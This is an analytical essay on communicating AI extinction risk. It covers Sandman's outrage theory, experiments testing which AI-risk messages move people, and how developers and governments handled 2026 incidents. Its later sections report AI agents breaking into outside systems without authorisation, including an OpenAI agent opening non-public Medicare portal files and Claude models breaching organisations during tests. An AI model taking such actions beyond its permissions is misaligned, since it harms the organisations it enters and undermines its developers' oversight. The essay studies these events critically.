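Upsetting people briefly is much easier than keeping them upset. When people first hear of a frightening risk, they often overreact for a while, then put it in context and calm down. Sandman calls this an adjustment reaction. Lasting change is much slower. He cites the conventional wisdom that hardhats, seatbelts and smoke alarms each took at least a generation to become routine. A surge of concern after an AI incident may be only an adjustment reaction, and we can't tell from a poll taken a week later whether it will last.

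Sandman's law of conservation of outrage sets a further limit on warnings. He holds that temperament mostly determines how much outrage a person has, so a warning about one risk has to draw outrage away from other causes. Apathy about any particular risk is therefore normal and needs no explanation. He finds this reassuring for people reluctant to frighten the public, since their warnings will not make anyone more fearful overall.

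The law is hard to test because it makes an exception for emergencies, when people draw on reserves. Sandman's main evidence is that calls to pollution hotlines fell sharply in the weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but those weeks were clearly an emergency, so by his own rule people should have had outrage to spare. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed people in Britain in 2019 and again in June 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, and found little sign that worry about climate change had fallen. That is evidence against a fixed supply of worry, unless the pandemic also counts as an emergency.

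The "law" is better understood as a warning about competition for attention. Sandman advises companies not to build a controversial facility in a town that has just defeated another one, because the committee that stopped the first will be looking for a new target. His reasoning is useful for AI because dozens of American communities have recently stopped or delayed a data centre, and their organisers may briefly be looking for something else to oppose.

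### What campaigners learned from the bomb and the climate

In the early 1980s Helen Caldicott, an Australian paediatrician, travelled the United States describing what a nuclear warhead would do to the town she was speaking in. Insiders called the speech the "bombing run". It recruited thousands of activists, and hundreds of them gave their own versions of it. But by 1984 the director of Physicians for Social Responsibility, the group Caldicott had revived, thought the speech's time had passed. Someone had interrupted it to say they knew all that and ask what they could do.

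Sandman and Valenti argue that most Americans had by then gone numb, rather than being apathetic or openly afraid, and that describing the nuclear blast again would numb them further. They prescribe anger, love, hope and action instead.

Anger directs attention at whoever is responsible, whereas guilt and depression turn it inwards. Love gives people something to protect, and activists said they kept going more for others than for themselves. Hope includes the belief that a remedy exists and that one's own effort counts. Of the three, hope has the strongest evidence, from a 1983 study by Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw. Anti-nuclear activists thought nuclear war more likely than the general public did and worried about it more, but they were also more likely to think people could prevent it. The study cannot show whether hope made them activists or activism made them hopeful.

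Although action is last on the list, people often act first. People who sign a petition, perhaps only to be polite, become more willing to read the leaflet because they now want reasons for having signed. Sandman and Valenti recommend a first step that is easy, public, likely to succeed and not absurdly small compared with the threat, but few first steps against an AI catastrophe are big enough to meet that last condition.

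Sandman (2009), in *Climate Change Risk Communication*, applies the same reasoning to global warming. Alarming news makes apathetic people more interested, at least for a while, but drives people in denial further into it. He expects that Al Gore's documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* would rouse some passengers who happened to see it on an aeroplane and repel others. For people in or near denial, he recommends crisis communication instead.

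Sandman also thinks activists are poor judges of what will motivate other people. In the 1970s, his students at the University of Michigan showed people photographs of sunsets and wild animals alongside ones of junkyards and smokestacks. Committed environmentalists found the ugly pictures more motivating, while students with little interest in the environment preferred the beautiful ones. Sandman recalled this about 30 years later and warned that he probably remembers it as more definitive than it was. Still, people who have spent years thinking about AI catastrophe would be wise not to assume that a message that moves them will move others.

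No one knows how common denial is. Sandman admits that he could find little quantitative evidence either way, even for climate change. He also uses denial to explain cases that might count against his model. In the 1990s he expected a great controversy over endocrine disruptors, chemicals that interfere with hormones, because they had nearly all the outrage factors. It never came, and he concluded that people were too terrified to think about them. He may be right, but if uproar confirms the model and silence is attributed to denial, no public reaction could contradict it. The public's calm about loss of control of AI, which also has most of the outrage factors, therefore needs a better explanation.

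### Rewriting an extinction warning

Suppose a campaigner begins with "AI could cause human extinction." This sentence doesn't specify a goal, audience or action. The untested drafts below apply Sandman's methods, but the choices and wording are not his.

Take an apathetic audience first. The goal might be to have people telephone a state senator in support of a law requiring independent tests of the most powerful AI systems before release. A promising audience is a group of residents who have just stopped a data centre. They care about power bills and have hardly thought about loss of control, but they are organised, and they know how to lobby. They already resent companies that make decisions without asking them, which supplies the appeal. The best messenger is someone who spoke at the council hearing, and the best medium is the group's own meeting. The message might be:

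> "We stopped them from building here without asking us. The same companies are building AI systems that some leading scientists fear nobody will be able to control. Experts disagree about how likely that is. I want somebody independent to test those systems before they're released. Here's the senator's number. The call takes two minutes."

The sentence about disagreement weakens the message slightly, but it belongs there. Under Sandman's standard of "communicative accuracy", communicators may not simplify a message by leaving out facts that would damage their credibility if the audience learned them elsewhere. The standard also rules out the phrase "the same companies" where it is untrue, such as when the developer has nothing to do with advanced AI.

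If the residents are torn, the speaker can apply the seesaw and use a different middle: "Most AI researchers think we'll probably be fine. When somebody surveyed them in 2023, the typical answer was a 5% chance of disaster." The speaker then stops and lets the audience decide whether 5% is reassuring.

A person in denial needs a different message. She may have read a good deal about AI, slept badly and stopped reading. More facts about the danger would drive her further off, and so would telling her not to be afraid. Sandman's advice is to treat the fear as legitimate, show that one is bearing it oneself, and offer a choice of things to do in the company of other people. He also recommends talking about what "people" feel, so as not to accuse the listener of a feeling she may not want to admit. A friend would be a better messenger than a scientist, and might say:

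> "A lot of people find this hard to think about. I do too, and some weeks I don't think about it at all. I keep at it because of my kids, and because I like the people I do it with. You could sign the petition for independent testing, write a letter with us on Tuesday, or just come and listen. Laws get started through small steps like these."

Extinction has disappeared from the text because she already knows about it. The goal is the same law, but the first request is smaller.

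A public message reaches both apathetic people and people in denial, and campaigners usually can't tell which they are talking to. Sandman's advice for the two groups overlaps only on efficacy, because a sense of futility goes with both apathy and denial. A speaker who doesn't know the audience should therefore spend most of the time on what people can do.

### Side effects

Warnings can antagonise the people they are meant to persuade. Sandman reports research in which open attempts to make people feel guilty provoked reactance: people grew angry at the speaker and moved further from the speaker's position. Messages about second-hand smoke persuaded few smokers to quit out of guilt, though they made non-smokers more willing to complain. Telling people who enjoy chatbots that they are helping to destroy humanity would probably be no more effective.

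People may also reject a warning because they associate it with their political opponents. Sandman gives the example of a conservative who hears about global warming mainly from liberals, whose remedies all involve more regulation. The conservative finds it easier to decide that the scientists are wrong than to give up a political philosophy. Sandman thinks activists make this worse when they seem to welcome the sacrifices they demand or scorn technical fixes that would make the sacrifices unnecessary. He recommends that they express regret about the sacrifices, and says it is hard to find a climate message that calls giving up large cars a sad necessity.

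AI could follow the same path, because the usual remedies again involve regulation. In YouGov's September 2026 poll, Democrats already took AI's risks more seriously than Republicans did, but a single poll can't show that warnings caused the gap. Republicans may trust business more or be following their party's leaders. Showing that warnings were the cause would require evidence that the gap widened among people who heard them but not among similar people who didn't.

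Anger at those responsible may help a campaign, but it has to be directed at people, and some peace campaigners objected to this in 1986. Sandman and Valenti quote Edward Snyder, a Quaker lobbyist, who feared that naming an enemy leads quickly to dehumanising others. They agree that he has a point, but answer that one can be angry without being violent.

Two incidents show why the worry applies to AI. In November 2025, WIRED reported, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices after an alleged threat from someone formerly associated with Stop AI, a protest group that says it is committed to non-violence. After the firebomb attack on Sam Altman's home the following April, police arrested a man who had written about existential risk. Neither case proves that warnings cause violence. Millions of people have heard that AI might end the world and have threatened nobody,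 and someone inclined to violence may find a cause anywhere. But when a campaign reaches millions, one such person is enough to do serious harm, and a persuasion experiment that measures average effects would not detect him.

Frightened people may also take the wrong precaution. Sandman has accused American health officials of exaggerating the dangers of e-cigarettes so badly that smokers may see no reason to switch from cigarettes, which are probably far more dangerous. He has also written about precautions that make people feel safer than they are. Both mistakes are possible with AI. If people are frightened enough to demand action but have no clear idea what would help, they could be satisfied by a law that sounds strict yet leaves the most dangerous systems untested.

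## Experiments that tested messages about AI risk

Most of the evidence about how warnings work concerns radon, smoking, nuclear weapons and climate change, but researchers have recently begun to test warnings about AI. Their results bear on a dispute among campaigners about whether to open with human extinction or with a present or nearby harm, such as job loss, harm to a child or a local data centre's demand for power.

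Two studies compared many messages about AI, and messages about extinction ranked last in both. That ranking is probably right, but it doesn't show whether those messages fail or just work slightly less well than the others, which campaigners need to know.

### Choosing the best and the worst

Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 American adults online on 20 and 21 October 2025 to learn which of 18 short messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They had written three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and the least compelling.

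This method is called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. People who rate messages one at a time tend to rate them all highly, whereas a forced choice makes them distinguish between messages. The simplest score for a message is the number of times people chose it as best, minus the number of times they chose it as worst, divided by the number of times they saw it. Each message here appeared about 3,500 times (1,063 × 15 × 4 ÷ 18), which is enough for a fairly stable ranking.

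MaxDiff scores show only relative preference. Every question produces one "best" and one "worst", so the scores balance out around zero however good or bad the messages are. The usual statistical model has the same limitation. It gives each message i an appeal, uᵢ, and sets the chance that someone picks it as best from a group at exp(uᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(uⱼ) over every message j in the group. Adding the same amount, c, to every message's appeal multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by exp(c), so the chance stays the same. MaxDiff therefore can't distinguish a country where all 18 messages would make people protest from one where none would interest them.

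Messages about jobs ranked first. Messages about children also did well, whatever their wording, including among people without children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. People more often chose messages on the other three themes as worst. Existential risk had the lowest score and ranked last or second-last in most demographic groups, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth.

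Each theme had only three messages. One of the mental health messages, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, did badly enough to lower the whole theme's average, while the other two averaged about zero. Clumsy wording could have lowered the average for existential risk in the same way. But a message's theme mattered more than its persuasive tactic, so better wording alone would probably not have made existential risk the top theme.

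The paper concludes that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public", but MaxDiff can't show that. The study lacked a comparison group that saw no message, and the score doesn't measure whether anyone became angrier or more frightened, or acted afterwards. Participants were also judging what would move them, and those judgments may be wrong.

The researchers have a professional interest in the result. Two work for Seismic, one for the campaign agency Blue State and one for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that advises on technology policy. They present the test as validation of a strategy they argue for earlier in the paper. This doesn't make the ranking wrong, but it is a reason for independent researchers to repeat the test.

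Their explanation of the ranking is less well supported than the ranking itself. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and have no personal experience they can relate to an AI takeover, but they concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. Their own example casts doubt on the first. They credit *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, with rousing the public, and explain that viewers could imagine such destruction because of Hiroshima and memories of the Second World War. If viewers could bear to watch their own deaths in a nuclear war, fear of death is probably not the main reason extinction messages do badly, and lack of experience is the better explanation.

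### Eleven arguments and a petition

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial of 11 arguments about AI with 3,467 participants. The arguments included environmental damage, job loss, biased algorithms, surveillance and human extinction. The environmental argument was the best predictor of willingness to act. Job loss ranked much lower, and extinction ranked last. Social Change Lab describes the results in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally*, published in Truthout.

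According to *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post by a technology entrepreneur, the trial took place in March 2026 with British adults, and the researchers registered their plans in advance. The post also gives scores on an index of willingness to act, and the table lists them beside the American ranking.

| Theme | American ranking, October 2025 | British index, March 2026 |
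|---|---|---|
| Environment | Not tested | 100 |
| Jobs | First of six | 58 |
| Children | Second of six | Not tested as a separate theme |
| Relationships | Not tested as a separate theme | 38 |
| Extinction | Last of six | 14 |

The studies agree that jobs beat extinction. They don't disagree about which theme is best, because the Americans never saw an environmental message.

Neither account explains how Social Change Lab built the index. The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the group set the most effective argument at 100 and scored the others relative to it. If so, 14 is a percentage of the top argument's effect, not of people, and the actual difference between the two arguments could be large or small. To use invented numbers, the scores would be 100 and 14 if the environmental argument raised willingness to act by 0.35 points on a seven-point scale and the extinction argument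 raised it by 0.05, a difference of 0.3 points. The scores would be the same if the gains were 2.1 and 0.3, a much larger difference of 1.8 points.

The post is also second-hand and has mistakes elsewhere. It repeats the unsupported claim that concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36%, and it credits Trippenbach and colleagues with the idea that an extinction story lacks a hero or a survivor, which is not one of their three barriers. But its ranking matches Social Change Lab's own account, so the order of the arguments is more trustworthy than the gaps between them.

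According to the post, more than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. A signature is better evidence than a stated intention, but this figure covers everyone in the trial, whatever they had read. Testing whether the environmental argument caused more people to sign would require the share of signers for each argument, and preferably for a group that read nothing about AI.

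The trial may also have been too small to find modest differences in signing. If the participants were spread evenly over the 11 arguments, about 315 people read each one. With roughly a quarter of them signing, a comparison between two arguments would reliably detect only differences of about ten percentage points or more, although most campaigns would welcome a gain of three.

### Concern about weapons, action on water

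*Monthly contestation updates* (2026), the Contentious Politics of AI Network's newsletter about opposition to AI, describes Social Change Lab's research quite differently. It reports that AI-enabled warfare, such as drones that operate without meaningful human oversight, causes the most concern and is therefore the issue most likely to prompt protest.

The two accounts can be reconciled if they describe different outcomes. Someone can be horrified by autonomous weapons but see nothing to do about them, and be only moderately worried about a data centre's water use but ready to sign something. The trial does not support the newsletter's inference that concern leads to action. If it reliably did, warfare should have ranked first for willingness to act as well as for concern.

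In Seismic's five-country survey, 60% of respondents were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs, but on the British index, jobs scored 58 and relationships 38. The comparison is rough because the samples and questions differ, but it is another reason not to choose a campaign's theme based on polls of concern.

The news may also have affected the answers, so a trial in a different month might have ranked the harms differently. The newsletter appeared when the Pentagon's dealings with AI companies and the American attacks on Iran were prominent in the news. The forum post reports that anger about child safety rose in participants' written comments during the week when a scandal peaked over users making sexualised fake images of real people with Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X.

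### Anger and fear

Sandman uses "outrage" for both fear and anger, so it matters whether they have the same effect. Social Change Lab itself reports that anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action, ahead of fear and anxiety. According to the forum post, anger was the only emotion that predicted action, which is a stronger claim.

If anger is what moves people, a campaign could frighten them and still gain nothing. An extinction warning could easily fail this way, because it dwells on the danger and may never mention who is responsible. In the environmental argument, the culprit is named and has filed a planning application.

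The researchers randomly assigned the arguments people read, not the emotions they felt, so people who already resent AI companies may both report anger and sign a petition, whichever argument they read. To separate the effects of anger and fear, researchers would need to test two versions of the same warning with identical facts, one emphasising who made the decision and the other emphasising what might happen. They would then check that the first made people angrier and the second made them more afraid, and compare how many people in each group signed.

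Social Change Lab also expected anger to matter. In Waging Nonviolence (2025), it had already called grievance, which it equated with anger, the most obvious ingredient of a successful movement. In its funding proposal on Manifund, a site that raises money for charitable projects, it promised evidence that AI safety campaigners could use immediately. Its recent donors included the Climate Emergency Fund. Registering a trial in advance leaves less room for such expectations to affect the analysis. Social Change Lab also warned in the proposal that messages that work in a controlled setting may fail to mobilise people outside it.

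### Whether extinction stories crowd out other worries

Some critics object that extinction warnings distract people from the harm AI does now. Hoes and Gilardi's three experiments, published in *PNAS* in 2025, tested this objection. Participants read news headlines, and some saw ones that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites the result as good news for both camps, because existential-risk stories made people more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about immediate harms.

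Unlike MaxDiff, this design can show that a message had an effect. Extinction stories lead people to say they are more concerned, at least for a few minutes. The two ranking studies are compatible with this result, because a message can raise concern and still be less compelling than one about jobs.

The result also bears on Sandman's law of conservation of outrage, but does not refute it. If people had a fixed amount of worry for AI, more concern about catastrophe should have reduced their concern about discrimination or lost jobs. But the law is about outrage, which demands more of a person than giving a higher rating on a questionnaire, and any extra outrage could have displaced outrage about something unrelated to AI.

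*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a much larger change. Its survey respondents attended a book talk at Harvard University that included a two-sided conversation about existential risk. Before the event, their median estimate of the probability of existential risk from advanced AI, if its development went ahead unimpeded, was 50%. Afterwards the median was 70%, and 96% agreed that the risk should be a global priority.

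This audience was unusual because its members had chosen to spend an evening on the subject and gave a starting estimate ten times the 5% that the median AI researcher gave in 2023, although the researchers, unlike the attendees, were not told to imagine unimpeded development. There was no comparison group, and the before-and-after figures don't show how many attendees still believed 70% a month later. The paper takes a modest correlation (0.29) between changes in people's estimates and changes in their confidence as a sign that they had genuinely updated their beliefs, but an audience carried along by a good speaker would produce the same correlation.

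Participants who knew least about the subject beforehand changed their estimates most, with a correlation of −0.38 between familiarity and the size of the change. The survey of AI experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* is consistent with this pattern. After the experts read short texts on AI safety, their concern rose slightly, but the rise was too small to distinguish from chance. They liked an excerpt on alignment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell best, though this does not show that it changed their views.

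### When somebody answers back

In most of these tests, people read one side's case and then answered questions. A real campaign has opponents, who will reply to it.

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed a representative sample of 2,142 Americans either positive or negative accounts of AI's effect on the environment. The positive account made people more optimistic, less supportive of regulation and more willing to have the government subsidise AI adoption. A developer who promises that AI will help cut emissions may therefore weaken a campaign based on the best-performing British argument, which was about water and power.

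In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) report a preregistered experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Signatures on Change.org petitions were one of their measures. They found widespread pessimism about AI's effect on work, substantial demand for government intervention and considerable potential to mobilise people. They also tested competing political narratives about AI's economic effects and found, in the words of their subtitle, that "Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential".

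That should worry campaigners who plan to lead with jobs, since it is hard to stop politicians from talking about unemployment. It may also explain part of the difference between MaxDiff tests, which present jobs messages without a party label, and public life, where concern about AI and jobs has led to little organised action.

People's views on job loss also depend on details that a slogan omits. Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* describes a survey, carried out in 11 countries in spring 2024, that presented different scenarios for AI at work. Demand for strict regulation fell sharply when the scenario included new jobs alongside the lost ones. It was highest when firms cut jobs without making any extra profit. Sandman's fairness factor would suggest that people would instead be angriest when owners gained from workers' losses. Perhaps respondents judged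 the change by whether it benefited anyone, rather than by who got the money. Either way, they wanted stricter rules for AI at work, which need not include any rule about losing control of it.

### Persuading members of Parliament

ControlAI, a campaign group that warns directly about extinction risk, has had its best-known success with politicians. IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* reports the group's claim that more than 100 British parliamentarians from different parties support its call for stronger safeguards on advanced AI. According to the forum post, which otherwise argues against leading with extinction, a team of three won this support by talking about catastrophic risk.

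The campaign achieved an impressive result for three people's work, but it wasn't an experiment, because nobody briefed a similar group of parliamentarians about child safety or jobs to see whether more of them would sign. The Commons and the Lords together have well over a thousand members, so the hundred supporters are a small minority and may already have been sympathetic. Supporting a statement also takes little effort, and the post itself says that Britain's AI bill has stalled.

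The other evidence fits poorly with the idea that elites respond to warnings of extinction and the public doesn't. The Harvard audience were members of the public, though unusual ones, and they responded strongly. The AI experts, who are clearly an elite, hardly responded.

The setting may matter more than the audience. A parliamentarian in a private briefing hears the whole argument, can raise objections and can then act on it, such as by asking a minister a question or voting for an amendment, while a person in a MaxDiff survey reads one line and moves on. Testing whether politicians respond differently from ordinary voters would require giving both groups the same briefing and a request of similar difficulty.

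### The case for starting close to home

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to keep catastrophe in mind. But they argue that politicians will act against the wishes of a powerful industry only when voters consider AI important, and that the quickest way to persuade voters of this is to emphasize present harms. Public anger over suicides linked to chatbots, for instance, could lead to mandatory testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. The same rules could help restrain systems that people might lose control of.

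Their model is environmental policy, which combined air quality, biodiversity and energy security into a single cause. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* likewise credits the climate movement with making a global problem tangible by linking it to immediate harms such as traffic pollution.

The forum post cites a British precedent. After a girl, Molly Russell, died, her father campaigned about the harmful material Instagram's algorithm had shown her. The Online Safety Act that followed covered much more than Instagram or suicide, and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots. The post argues that the law has survived ridicule and a large petition for its repeal because voters in every party care about children's safety.

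The precedent shows that one harm can lead to rules about neighbouring harms, but loss of control is less closely related. A test of whether a chatbot encourages a teenager to hurt himself would not reveal whether a system would copy itself to another computer or resist being switched off. A single law could require both tests, but only if somebody asked for the second. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that a campaign could get no further than age limits for chatbots, or could help the industry dismiss the subject as a moral panic. The post calls the claim that the two kinds of regulation overlap its least proven.

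Its American example supports the opposite conclusion. In 2025 California passed a law on companion chatbots and SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Legislators were working on catastrophic risk before they passed the chatbot law, since the governor had vetoed a stronger bill on frontier AI in 2024. The two laws therefore don't show that concern spread from children to catastrophe. New York and Illinois have since passed frontier-safety laws too. None of these states had a mass movement against loss of control, which suggests that direct argument with legislators can produce law without one.

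### The case for saying it plainly

The careers charity 80,000 Hours argues in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that people who fear a catastrophe should say so to their friends, families and colleagues. It says large majorities already think AI is advancing dangerously fast but do not yet regard it as extremely important. It argues that people decide which views are sensible partly by listening to those they trust, so keeping quiet suggests that there is nothing to worry about. The charity also expects politicians to fear being blamed for a disaster they had been warned about.

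On this view, a campaign about water might make voters care more about AI without making them care more about loss of control. Transformer argues that the AI safety movement should build on people's existing feelings of unfairness, but says the movement's traditional advocates may have to give up some control of their narrative. Their allies might then be people who would be satisfied by a cheaper electricity bill.

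Average effects may also be the wrong measure, because a movement needs a few people who will work for it for years as well as many who will sign a petition. If an extinction warning turned one reader in a thousand into a committed organiser, a trial with 315 readers per argument would be expected to produce only 0.3 organisers from that warning. The trial would most likely find none, and the warning would appear to have failed. There is no evidence that extinction warnings recruit organisers at that rate, but many people now working on AI safety say such a warning motivated them, and Trippenbach and colleagues say the same of themselves.

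Turnout at protests does not settle the matter either. The forum post contrasts PauseAI's London march with the larger numbers of people who oppose data centres. But PauseAI shared that march with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with AI's existing harms, and according to *one year of pauseai uk*, the two groups were present in equal numbers. Since half the marchers came with Pull the Plug, the size of the march is a poor measure of how many people warnings about extinction can draw. The march also does not show that present harms draw more people, since Pull the Plug brought no more than PauseAI did.

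### Closeness, or something to do

Proximate harms may mobilise people because people can do something about them, although both sides tend to assume the reason is that these harms are close. Social Change Lab itself says that local decisions about data centres give organisers an advantage.

Campaigners who talk about extinction can do little to improve their message if closeness is what counts, but if efficacy is, they can add a specific, credible request, much as practical help led willing homeowners to order radon tests. The 80,000 Hours article pairs candour with concrete tasks, an approach that relies on efficacy being what counts.

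A fairly simple experiment could separate the two. Researchers would give people a warning about either a data centre or loss of control, with or without a request to call a named legislator, and count the calls. They would need about 1,250 people in each of the four groups to detect a rise in calling from 25% to 30%, and more to tell whether the request helped one warning more than the other. They could contact the same people six weeks later to see whether the effect had lasted. They could also ask readers of the data centre warning how much they worried about loss of control. If those readers were no more worried than a group who read nothing, starting with a local issue would look much less promising as a way to prevent a catastrophe.

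Researchers should also repeat the earlier tests, because all of them predate July 2026, when AI agents broke into the computers of the software company Hugging Face. If Trippenbach and colleagues are right that people dismiss an AI takeover because nothing in their experience resembles it, messages about loss of control should do better now than they did in October 2025. Showing the same 18 messages to a new sample would take two days. But MaxDiff only ranks messages against each other, so a higher rank for loss of control could mean either that fear of it had risen or that interest in jobs had faded. To tell which, the researchers would need to add a group that saw no message.

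## How AI developers and governments respond to public alarm

In 2026, AI companies and governments had to respond to people who were upset after AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into outside computers. Campaigners, by contrast, mostly deal with people who are too calm about AI. Sandman spent much of his career advising organisations facing an upset public. He tells them to reduce people's outrage if the hazard is small, but to take a different approach if it is large.

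### How to lower outrage

In *The Outrage Industries*, Sandman blames his own clients for public outrage, though they often ask whether journalists and activists are at fault. He thinks excessive outrage about small hazards comes mostly from organisations that are unresponsive and untrustworthy, so reducing it has to start with how those organisations behave.

In *Reducing Outrage*, Sandman (1998) advises companies to claim the middle ground. A company that deserves a B-minus can't get away with giving itself an A, although its critics can get away with giving it an F. The company should also keep apologising for past misconduct until the people it wronged are ready to move on, and admit current problems before it knows whether it can solve them. If it improves, it should credit the regulators or activists who forced it to, because people more readily believe in good behaviour that was forced.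 It should also share control by letting outsiders check its performance and hold it to account.

Developers and governments should share bad news early. Sandman's list of 50 ways to reduce outrage begins with telling people bad news they already know, presumably because silence about a known problem looks like a cover-up.

Reassurance does the opposite of most of this. Sandman expects "terribly dangerous" to win against "perfectly safe". Data alone does little better in his view, because outraged people pay little attention to information about hazard. That is too strong as a general rule, since the Carolina homeowners became less angry when researchers explained clearly how small their radiation risk was. But the homeowners got their figures from an independent scientist they trusted, and a company that has just broken into somebody's computer can't be that kind of source.

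Outrage management also differs from public relations, which Sandman (2016), in *Three Ways to Manage Controversies*, describes as an attempt to win over people who are barely interested. Outrage management is aimed at opponents, and may require a company to endorse their best arguments and drop its own weakest ones. Sandman calls lawyers and outrage managers "natural antagonists". Lawyers tend to dislike the approach because an apology can increase a client's liability.

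### What changes in a crisis

In a crisis, people need their fear because it motivates them to take precautions. AIHA's *Effective Communication About Risk to People* quotes Sandman, who says the communicator's job is to help people bear their outrage, "sustain it, and act on it".

In *Managing Justified Outrage* (2008), Sandman advises officials to start talking before they have all the facts, say which facts are missing, and warn that they will make mistakes. He says they should never mock people's fears or reassure people with more confidence than the evidence supports. They should also give people things to do and choices to make.

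Sandman advises officials who have made a mistake to keep admitting it. During the 2001 anthrax attacks, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention failed to realise that spores could escape from a sealed envelope, and postal workers died. Julie Gerberding, who led the agency's response, thought it unprofessional to dwell on the error. Sandman told the agency to mention it as often and as apologetically as possible, so that postal workers could stop thinking about the agency's failure and focus on protecting themselves.

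This advice depends on distinguishing useful outrage from harmful outrage. Fear of the danger is useful, and so is anger at whoever caused it, such as terrorists. Anger at the people managing the emergency is harmful because it distracts everyone from precautions. The distinction works for a hurricane but not very well for AI, where the company that creates the danger may also be managing the response. Most precautions against losing control of AI are also political, so anger at a developer may get them adopted.

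### The Medicare portal, step by step

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The company had been testing the agent by asking it to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions. OpenAI says the agent did not see patients' records.

The hack was a small hazard because it did little direct harm, but it had many outrage factors. A foreign company's AI system had entered the files of a trusted public institution, nobody in Australia had agreed to the test, and experts called the hack the first of its kind. It was also a real, if minor, case of an AI system acting without its developer's authorisation. Australians could reasonably worry little about the stolen statistics but still be alarmed by what a more capable agent might do.

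Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and texts released to parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of test and training runs. The company then waited at least 29 days to tell the Australian government. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, later said it had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Sandman advises against waiting for them. OpenAI still deserves some credit for looking for such incidents and reporting this one. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach otherwise.

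When OpenAI notified the Australian government of a breach, it saw the hazard but missed what Sandman calls outrage. At 2.42 in the morning on 10 September, the company emailed an address where members of the public report security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, noticed the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office did not hear about the breach for nine days. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports Kwon's explanation that people at the company had thought of the breach as "a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts.

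OpenAI also said in the email that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, such as passwords. But Mediafax's *Compania OpenAI și-a cerut scuze public*, a Romanian report on the company's later apology, lists credentials among the things the agent retrieved. If Mediafax is right, the first reassurance was wrong. Errors of this kind are why Sandman tells organisations to stress that early findings may change.

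In late September, Australians learned of the breach from their prime minister, Anthony Albanese, who announced it in New York before a speech at the United Nations. OpenAI may not have been solely responsible for losing the chance to tell them first, since the released messages show government staff worrying that the company would go public before they were ready.

On 28 September, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The company admitted that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation and that it had responded badly, and it listed changes. Sandman would approve of nearly all of this. He might cut the line that calls the breach "a new kind of cyber incident which represents an emerging global challenge", because it makes one company's failure sound like everybody's problem.

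Kwon flew to Sydney for a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October and began with another apology. "Our response here was not good enough," he said, adding that it is better to inform people "even with partial information". This closely matches Sandman's advice. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear, which weakened the apology. As the Straits Times reported in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, Altman would have attracted far more coverage.

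Kwon also suggested that Australian organisations spend more on protecting their websites. They probably should, but Kwon's company was the one that got in, which changes how the advice sounds.

OpenAI's actions by then were better evidence of change. It had begun monitoring models in real time during tests, and it alerted the New South Wales government within 48 hours of discovering another intrusion. Kwon also said the company would support mandatory reporting. That would mean giving up some control, although the government was already considering such a rule.

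On 10 November, Albanese announced a regulator to enforce standards on every company offering the most advanced AI in Australia, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Companies would have to control serious risks and quickly report cases of AI acting against its developers' intentions, or face financial penalties. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* adds that the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review, including one to consider making it a crime to fail to prevent harm by an AI model.

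Albanese described the danger much as Sandman would have wanted, saying that the direct effects had been minor but the issue was serious and the effects could be worse elsewhere. His deputy, Richard Marles, was less careful. He told Australians to have "an enormous sense of confidence" in the country's cybersecurity, a month after the government had taken several websites offline for urgent repairs. The government had not published the full review, apparently for national security reasons, so people couldn't check whether the confidence was justified.

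After the September apology, Albanese called OpenAI constructive and open, but he still went ahead with the regulator. This matches Sandman's prediction that a good apology calms people who have a sound complaint but doesn't stop them opposing what they have reason to oppose. One politician's change of tone is weak evidence, however. An August survey found that 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity, but it came before the news of the breach, so it can't show how the public responded to the apology.

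### How Anthropic's disclosure compares

Anthropic had itself announced similar incidents on 30 July, several weeks before OpenAI contacted Australia. Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that three Anthropic models had broken into real organisations during badly configured tests, with the earliest incident in April.

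Anthropic's promptness is harder to judge. Its announcement came about 12 weeks after its earliest breach, and OpenAI's email came 12 weeks after the Medicare breach, but a fair comparison would start from the day each company discovered what had happened. Anthropic also spoke after the attack on Hugging Face had made such incidents front-page news. By then, disclosing a breach was less damaging than it had been, and a company caught hiding one had more to lose.

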